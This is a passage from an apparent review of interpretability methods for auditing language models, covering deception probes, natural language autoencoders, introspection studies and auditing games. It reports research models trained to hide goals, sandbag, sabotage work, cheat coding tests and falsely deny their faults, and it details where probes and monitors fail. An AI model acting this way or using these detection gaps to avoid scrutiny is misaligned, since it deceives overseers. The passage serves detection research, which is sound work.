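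The NLA's explanations usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered had an explanation stating the cause. This fits how NLAs work, since each explanation describes a single state and not the computation that led to it. In the Russian case, too, the explanations showed what the model was representing, and people had to work out why.

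This test was demanding because Opus 4.8 is good at interpreting text and already had the full transcript. NLAs may be more useful when the activations of the model under study contain information that it can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of a book. It did better when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the text itself. But Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. An inspector with access to a stronger model may sometimes learn more by having it read the transcript than by reading the activations.

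### Asking the model itself

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA to asking the model about its internal state, although asking is the easiest method. First, a model asked afterwards whether a conversation was a test can reread the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time. Second, its answer might be deliberately false. An NLA's verbalizer receives only one activation, and its training rewards it for conveying what that activation contains.

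Whether models can report their own internal states is a separate question. Researchers study it by inserting a known state into a model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes adding the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices anything. Some Claude models could detect the change and name the concept, but not reliably.

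Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that a model's reports of concepts injected into its activations amount to introspection, because the model might detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection.

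Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a more exact task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to identify the position. Three open models averaged 44 to 66 percent accuracy on concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When the researchers injected nothing, the models still named a position 11 to 37 percent of the time, a high false positive rate for a diagnostic test.

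The same study helps explain why a model may fail to report a state it represents. One group of attention heads influences whether the model reports a change, and another helps select the position. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal values, the model tended to answer that nothing had happened, even though the second group still carried information about the position. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) describes a similar gap in a model with 32 billion weights. An injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, although the middle layers showed a clearer sign of the injection.

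*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether three open models could report a change made to their activations. Ferrara used a direction from earlier research that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear or sadness, added it while the models did neutral tasks, and then asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Even when the direction stayed active while the models answered, they named pain in at most 1.9 percent of trials at about the strength used in the earlier research.

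The pain direction nevertheless had a large effect on behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 percent under a sadness direction. A simple classifier trained on the activations distinguished the pain and sadness conditions with 98 to 100 percent accuracy. An inspector who relied on the model's answers would have missed this harmful state, even though it was easy to detect from the activations.

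Ferrara's experiment shows that a model's failure to mention a state is weak evidence that the state is absent, even if the model has no reason to lie. It doesn't show that the models felt anything. Ferrara also injected the state, and models might be better at reporting states that arise on their own.

Training can teach models to report injected states, at least those chosen in advance. Ferrara gave the two smaller models a small trainable addition and taught them to name the injected state. The models then reported pain correctly on every new task. This supports the basic idea behind activation oracles and NLAs, that a model can learn to describe states it doesn't report unprompted. But the skill transferred poorly to states left out of the training, and the models reported many of those as nothing. NLAs train on a much wider range of activations, but most of them come from ordinary text,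 where the states an inspector worries about are likely to be rare.

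## Testing for one named condition with probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one property in a model's activations, such as whether the model is lying. It detects only what its builders defined in advance, unlike a natural language autoencoder, whose output can cover any topic. But a probe gives a single score, so researchers can count how often it is right, which makes it the closest of these tools to a medical test.

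### Building a probe

Researchers first collect labelled examples, some honest and some deceptive, run the model on them and save the activations at a chosen layer. They then fit a list of weights w, one for each number in an activation, and a constant b. The score of a new activation h is

score = w · h + b

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the honest examples gave (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the deceptive ones gave (2, 3) and (3, 4). The simplest method sets w to the difference between the two averages, which is (2.5, 3.5) − (1.5, 0.5) = (1, 3). Setting b to −8 makes the score zero halfway between the averages. A new activation of (1, 3) scores 1 + 9 − 8 = 2, so the probe classifies it as deceptive. Many probes instead use logistic regression, which searches for the w and b that best predict the labels.

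To set the alarm threshold, researchers usually run the probe on ordinary honest replies and average the scores over each reply's tokens. They then choose a threshold, not necessarily zero, that only 1 percent of the replies exceed.

Scoring a token with a probe takes 2,304 multiplications in the small Gemma model, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists probing among the simple methods to try before anything more complicated. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses the example of a probe for cats to explain the main drawback. If the model represents cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as metaphors along different directions, a probe trained only on cats as pets could miss the other two.

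### Apollo Research's deception probe

In February 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a probe that many later studies build on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training examples, which come in pairs. One instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". After each instruction, Apollo's researchers insert the same statement as the model's reply, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They leave out the end of the statement so that the probe can't learn whether it is true. The model's activations in the two cases then differ only because of the instruction, and the researchers hope that this difference reflects an intention to deceive.

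Apollo tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B in quite different situations. In one, a simulated trading agent hides insider trading from its boss. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety test. Apollo reported a sensitivity of at least 96 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's code. The code set the threshold so that 1 percent of tokens exceeded it, rather than 1 percent of replies. The two percentages can be very different. Suppose 95 honest replies have 100 tokens each, 5 have only 10, and the threshold is exceeded by every token in the short replies and no others. Then 0.5 percent of tokens exceed the threshold, but 5 percent of replies do. With the threshold corrected, sensitivity on Apollo's role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

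### When the kind of lie changes

Natarajan and colleagues applied Apollo's method to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. Its AUC, the measure used for the backdoor detectors, was highest (0.984) on a game in which the model was instructed to lie. It was lowest (0.374) on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly.

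An AUC of 0.374 is worse than guessing. In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe scores honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

When they trained a separate probe on part of each dataset, it reached at least 0.993 on the rest in nine cases out of ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the two kinds of reply, but a direction learned in one setting may not work in another. A forum post, *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, found the same in five models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Average AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 on the type of data used for training and 0.468 on other types. Probes trained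 on role-play and tested on deliberate underperformance scored 0.157 to 0.273, so reversing their predictions would have worked much better.

LIARS' BENCH, a 2025 benchmark, covers six kinds of situation, including lies that researchers had trained into a model. Detectors did little better than guessing in many of these situations. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), they failed particularly when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie, which is when a probe would be most useful. Cooney and colleagues also cite *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), in which probes like Apollo's did poorly on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

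Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wanted to know whether the problem was the model's ability or the kind of lie. They told 31 open models to lie about trivia, and detectors generally did better on the more capable models. They then trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it. Some assumed the user was a woman, for example, and others deliberately failed maths questions in English.

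On these models, the Apollo-style probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.85 for lies on instruction. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest replies it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. A new probe, which reads the activation where the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

The Apollo-style probe's AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to score lies higher than honest replies. But the threshold chosen on ordinary text no longer worked for these models, so a developer would need a new reference range for each model and type of conversation.

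A language model that read the models' written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies where that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave the language model an advantage.

### A false statement, a role-play or a lie

These error rates are only as reliable as the labels used to compute them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a model systematically trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

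Suppose a model's instructions say that it is a guard and that someone has broken into the archive. An inspector asks whether the documents are safe, and the model says yes. There are at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | What produced the answer | Strategic deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The model overlooked the break-in | No |
| Reflex | Training taught it to give this answer to this kind of question | No |
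| Role-play | It is writing a guard's lines in a story | Unclear |
| Changed belief | Something in the prompt convinced it that the documents are safe | No |
| Strategy | It chose the answer for its effect on the inspector's beliefs | Yes |

The transcript could be the same in every case. Smith and colleagues compare strategy to a poker player's bluff, and reflexes to an opossum playing dead, which fools predators without planning to.

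They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar scenario from MASK, in which a guard reports to the US President. Gemini said the documents were secure, but surrounded the answer with descriptions of the guard's posture and voice, as if writing fiction. MASK would count this as dishonest. In another test, a user said the correct answer to a biology question would help them make a weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so the answer was unlikely to deceive the user.

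Prompts can also change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. But it readily dropped its MASK roles when they told it to stop role-playing.

Labelling errors are common. Cooney and colleagues had a model review the part of LIARS' BENCH that uses dangerous questions, and it disagreed with 34 percent of the "lying" labels and 13 percent of the "honest" ones. If the reviewer was always right, a perfect probe scored against the original labels would appear to have a sensitivity of only 66 percent and a false positive rate of 13 percent. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 review their labels, and about 25 percent changed.

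Training a model to hold a secret doesn't fully solve this, because researchers must still show that the model believes the secret. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing this is a form of lie detection, so researchers can test probes only on lies that some other method can already detect. Asking the model is unreliable too. A forum summary of *Did you lie?* reports that on 17 to 27 percent of questions, Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many test models, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar faults. The forum post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that probes only postpone the work of understanding a model, because researchers need that understanding to check the probe.

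### Looking for known falsehoods instead

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, rather than trying to detect intent. Most of their training examples contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so anyone can check the label by reading the conversation. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong. Some of their probes are larger than linear ones and combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

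The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to do something harmful alongside their assigned task. After each step, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. Their best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a false positive rate of 1 percent, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps by the agent Qwen3.5-397B than a monitor using Kimi K3, a leading open model. However, the researchers set the thresholds for that rate on the test data, so the probes could do worse in real use.

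Broad training data seems to explain much of the improvement, since results kept getting better as the researchers added examples. On most of the larger models, linear probes did nearly as well as larger probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) also attributes earlier failures to narrow training data. Probes trained on several writing styles reached an average AUC of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data.

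Hopkins and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained Gemma 3 models to judge transcripts of their own lies. These detectors reached an AUC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, and training on more kinds of lie didn't help. The two results may not conflict, though, because Hopkins and colleagues used about 5,000 examples at a time and their detectors were retrained language models rather than probes.

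Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on models that were asked about hidden goals. The same denial was true from one model and false from another, so no one could tell which was which from the transcript alone. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues. The probes' AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models and lowest, at 0.63, on a model trained to fail maths questions.

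But for these models, a simpler method that didn't read the activations did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with free users. It told both groups that it had no such goal. With business customers, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2 percent. With free users, it caught 2 percent, no better than chance, so an inspector who posed as a free user would have found nothing wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when serving free users.

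*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies lies that researchers did not plant. The Chinese models in the study often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the truth. The FIBS probes had an AUC of at least 0.98 on answers about these subjects for all but the smallest model tested. This is good evidence that the probes work on naturally occurring lies, though on a narrow range of subjects.

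### What an alarm means when deception is rare

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms, just as a backdoor scanner can. Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 95 percent, close to Apollo's original figure, and a false positive rate of 1 percent. A company runs it on 100,000 conversations, 100 of which are deceptive. The probe catches 95 of the deceptive conversations but also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 9 percent of its 1,094 alarms are correct.

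The result depends mainly on the base rate, meaning how common deception is:

| Deceptive conversations | Correct alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Researchers usually test probes on sets where a large share of the replies are deceptive, so nearly all of a probe's alarms in these tests may be correct. Nobody knows what that share is in ordinary use, and if it is small, most of the same probe's alarms could be false.

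A second test can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose the company applies another test with the same error rates to the 1,094 flagged conversations. It flags about 90 of the 95 deceptive ones and only 10 of the 999 honest ones, so 90 percent of the remaining alarms are correct. However, the two tests together miss about 10 deceptive conversations instead of 5.

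A second probe is unlikely to be independent of the first. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, and the scores of six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 remain and only 15 percent of the remaining alarms are correct. Comparing an agent's claims with a log of what it did would probably be a better second test, because fictional dialogue that causes a false alarm in a probe wouldn't necessarily affect the log.

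The false positive rate also depends on whether the company counts steps or tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured it per step, but an agent may take dozens of steps on one task, so the share of honest tasks with at least one false alarm could be far above 1 percent.

### A panel of probes

A developer could try to cover the whole model by training many probes, one each for deception, flattery, power-seeking and so on. False alarms would accumulate, as they do when a healthy person has many medical tests. With 100 independent probes, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent, 63 percent of fault-free conversations would set off at least one probe. Reducing that share to 1 percent would require a false positive rate of about 0.01 percent for each probe. To confirm that rate, the developer would have to test a probe on about 30,000 fault-free conversations without a false alarm. The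 probes would also need stricter thresholds, so they would miss more real faults.

Overlapping probes produce fewer false alarms in total, but they also add less coverage. The 16 deception probes fell into only four groups, with similar scores within each group. When Natarajan and colleagues created test conversations for each kind of deception, the probe built for that kind ranked among the best three in only half the cases. A probe's name is therefore weak evidence of what is wrong when it raises an alarm.

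Amodei's caution about training a model directly on its scan readings also applies to a panel. The research group FAR.AI examines this risk for lie detectors in *Avoiding AI Deception*.

A panel of probes can run on every conversation, but it looks only for the faults on its list. Even a probe for deception can miss some forms of it. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, argues that probe training should include deception without lying. A probe for false statements would have nothing to detect if a sales assistant truthfully said that a used car passed its last inspection but left out the crash that happened afterwards.

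Developers could add a probe for misleading omissions now that someone has thought to look for them. But nobody had a reason to build a probe for answering English prompts in Russian before Claude Opus 4.6 started doing it.

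## Testing the tools: planted faults and untrained networks

Researchers can score a probe against labelled examples, but most other tools produce descriptions, lists or diagrams, which are harder to mark right or wrong. Any of these tools should still find a fault that is present and report nothing when there is nothing to find. Researchers test the first by planting a fault, and the second by applying the tool to sound models or untrained networks.

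### A hidden goal and four teams

In an auditing game, one researcher plants a fault in a model and another looks for it. Olah's team played these games with image classifiers. In the best-known game for language models, from March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted would get high scores from reward models, the automated scorers used in training.

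Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the model's two stages of training. First, researchers trained the model on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases as common to all reward models. Some were harmless, like a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, like an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace this model's preference for chocolate.

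Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the weights and samples of the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed to find the goal despite extensive efforts.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) revealed features linked to the model's hidden goal that were active even on innocent questions. But Anthropic has since explained that the interpretability tools that succeeded in this game did so by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the training data. In another technique, which didn't use activations, the researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training had taught the model to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant, and Marks told VentureBeat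 that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans".

The game shows that people with enough access can find a well-hidden goal, but we can't tell from it how much inspecting the model's internals helped, because every winning team also had training data.

### Replacing the teams with agents

People can play an auditing game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools found the goal 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. At least one of four independent agents would succeed 43 percent of the time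 (1 − 0.87⁴), so much of the gain could come from making more attempts. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Data search and interpretability tools were both key to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that Bricken's agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented Oxford documents. The successful SAE may have been an indirect way to search for text that revealed the fault. A developer could train an SAE on all of its own data, but the SAE might never learn a feature for a fault that came from a handful of documents, or from no particular document.

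Bricken and colleagues built two other agents. One designs a test for a behaviour that researchers specify, and its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs. The other looks for any worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

### Finding the motive without the training data

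Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English, have succeeded in a version of this game where SAEs did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the Marks model to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. They trained an NLA and an SAE for the Marks model on ordinary text that contained none of the Oxford documents. To win, the agent had to find the model's odd habits and also establish that the model knew they exploited documented errors in reward models.

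Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents without one won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations across the reply, and found that they described the habit as a known reward model bias. The SAE had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

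This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal a motive that is very hard to find by other means. But the NLA started as a copy of the model under test, so it had already learned from the Oxford documents, and some of its explanations named the Oxford study. The test was fair in that respect, because a developer auditing a real model would also start from a copy. However, a motive that arose on its own might have no name in the training data for an NLA to repeat. At least 85 percent of these audits also failed to find the motive, so a single audit that finds nothing gives little reassurance.

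Ordinary text search worked very well when the agent knew where to look. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. An NLA gave them no advantage and was almost a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and spent their time searching those. An NLA did help these agents, but it didn't significantly increase the number of separate habits that agents found.

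### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One model with one hidden goal is a narrow test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 behaviours that included flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a lighter or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

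The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the table shows how some additional tools affected its results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
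| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three techniques above, without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

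The best three tools don't read activations. The five that do include SAEs, two kinds of steering and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. The fifth, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations into predictions of the next token. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had made the model:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of the five internal tools |
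|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Lighter | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

The internal tools helped most on the easiest models. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 added tools than with chat alone, and none of the tools improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

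Some tools did well on particular behaviours, which the averages don't show. In one case, the model was sceptical about AI regulation only when someone discussed specific laws. On the version trained on documents with the lighter concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the best chat-based tools. All five internal tools missed another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. But when a different tool had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

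### Why good evidence didn't always help

An agent can miss a fault even when a tool gives it a useful clue. One of the AuditBench models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

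Agents also made poor use of their tools. They never used plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents that read the automated test transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Steering the models towards honesty misled the agents, because the models reported faults they didn't have and the agents followed up on those reports.

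These results may underrate the internal tools, since a stronger agent or a skilled person could make better use of the same readings. The chat-based tools also had help from a second model that generated good prompts. But Sheshadri and colleagues did try to make the internal tools easier to use, filtering the SAE and oracle outputs in several stages because the raw readings were too long and noisy for the agent.

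The choice of behaviours probably also favoured conversation. Flattery and self-promotion appear in ordinary replies, so an auditor can find them by chatting. Conversation is less effective when a model hides an ability. In another 2025 auditing game, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from prompts and replies alone.

### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

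Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Each AuditBench behaviour came from a short period of training on one subject, and Minder and colleagues have shown that such training leaves readable traces in the activations. A fault that developed gradually, from many kinds of data, might leave no such trace. The method of planting can also favour a particular tool. Having the models continue raw text revealed 83 to 87 percent of the behaviours in those trained on documents, probably because they had learned about their behaviour from raw text. The gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations.

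In other ways, planted faults are harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked their models with prompts designed to extract confessions, then trained them on the attacks that had worked. Many natural faults are not concealed. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 did not hide that it was answering English speakers in Russian.

Audits are also hard to mark fairly when the original model has faults of its own. An agent that reports that a Llama model invents facts may be right, but it gets no credit unless someone planted that fault. TrojAI's testers had the same difficulty with natural shortcuts in clean models. Many of their detectors also failed on models from other rounds. A tool's success rate on one set of planted faults is therefore a weak guide to its success rate on another set, and an even weaker guide to its success rate on natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues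 say that nobody knows which way of planting faults best imitates future models, and they recommend testing tools on faults planted in many ways.

### Audits that include sound models

In AuditBench, the agent is told that the model has a planted behaviour and is given ten guesses, so it has no reason to report that the model is sound. The benchmark therefore measures sensitivity but not the false positive rate.

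In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two sound versions without this training. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each of the five models. Samuel Bowman, who also reviews the results in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each of the others.

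The agent's own summaries and scores revealed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. It had noticed sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but it lost these observations when it summarized thousands of conversations. The supposedly sound models had also misbehaved. One, for instance, gave a false report while acting as a monitor. If these models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models, average scores alone would have revealed all three saboteurs. How hard the diagnosis was depended heavily on which models served as the healthy comparison, a problem Jeong also encountered in Neural MRI.

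The audit examined only behaviour, and the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so the game was easier than the one Marks and colleagues devised. The audit also included only two sound models, which is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. An auditor who wrongly accuses 30 percent of sound models would still clear both about half the time (0.7² = 0.49).

### The salmon in the scanner

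In a famous 2009 study, a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis falsely identified small regions of the salmon's brain as responding.

The cause was the number of comparisons. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing to respond by accident, about 50 will appear to respond even in a dead fish. A simple correction divides the acceptable risk of a false finding by the number of voxels. Keeping the risk for the whole scan at 5 percent would then require a threshold that each voxel had only a one in a million chance of passing by accident. *Go Figure*, an article about the presentation of brain images, notes that no clusters remained after the salmon researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The study's message was only that researchers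 should make this correction, though people often cite it as proof that brain scans are unreliable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. The equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Several popular methods nevertheless produce plausible explanations of such networks:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, can look sensible after someone has scrambled the weights.
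- Probes can detect sentiment or grammar in random activations.
- SAEs find features that seem to have meanings.
- Searches for circuits can find them in random networks.

Some of these results are due to chance, and a correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. Others would remain after the correction because they are large, repeatable effects, but training did not cause them.

### What a probe finds in a random network

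A random network scrambles its input but preserves information about it. The word "terrible" consistently produces different activations from "wonderful", so a probe can learn to tell bad film reviews from good ones even though the network hasn't learned to recognize sentiment.

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to repeat the analysis on many random versions of the network and see how often they do as well as the real one. With B random versions, the p-value is

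p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random versions match the trained network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, it is 1/101, or about 0.01. A low p-value means random computation is unlikely to explain the result.

The paper tries this on BERT, with probes for the sentiment of film reviews. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it comes directly from the words.

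A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M encodes the locations of places. Probes predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the activations at its name. The model's token embeddings, before any layer had changed them, accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to 38 percent. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the end of the model their advantage over the random layers was well beyond what chance would explain. The trained layers therefore add some geographic information, but comparing the probes with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

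The same doubt applies to deception probes. If deceptive replies contain different words from honest ones, a probe could score well on a random network too. It might still be useful as an alarm, but it would be detecting differences in wording rather than the model's intentions, and a program using less compute could do that without any activations. The tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues on hidden goals are more convincing in this respect, because the wording of a denial revealed nothing about the goal.

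### SAE features without training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized copies of those models. A language model then labeled 100 features per SAE and used each label to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature.

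In many settings, especially for the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Measures of reconstruction were also similar. Scores dropped almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's starting numbers with fresh noise every time it appeared. Apparently, giving a word the same starting numbers each time is enough to produce features that people can label.

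The features themselves differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "bridge" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits (log₂ 8). In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

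Given this result, a developer can't defend a list of features by pointing to good average scores. Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with SAEs that they had prevented from learning properly. Steering experiments do show that some SAE features, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, affect what a trained model does, which a label score can't establish. Heap and colleagues suggest that their result may arise because language already consists of sparse, overlapping concepts that a random network preserves, or because random networks create or strengthen such a structure.

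### Several explanations for one network

Comparing a network with random ones rules out explanations that would fit anything, but it can't determine which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards this as the deeper problem and illustrates it with a tiny system. The input X is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1.

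A researcher looking for the circuit behind this behaviour could switch off B and find that A alone reproduces every output. Another could switch off A and find the same of B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. A third might disable each component in turn, see no change either time, and wrongly conclude that neither matters. Similar redundancy could explain why the 30 disturbances in Neural MRI left Gemma's answer unchanged.

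Forcing a component to take a value it would not normally have does separate the explanations:

| Test | Real output | Predicted if only A matters | Predicted if only B matters | Predicted if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X is 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X is 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

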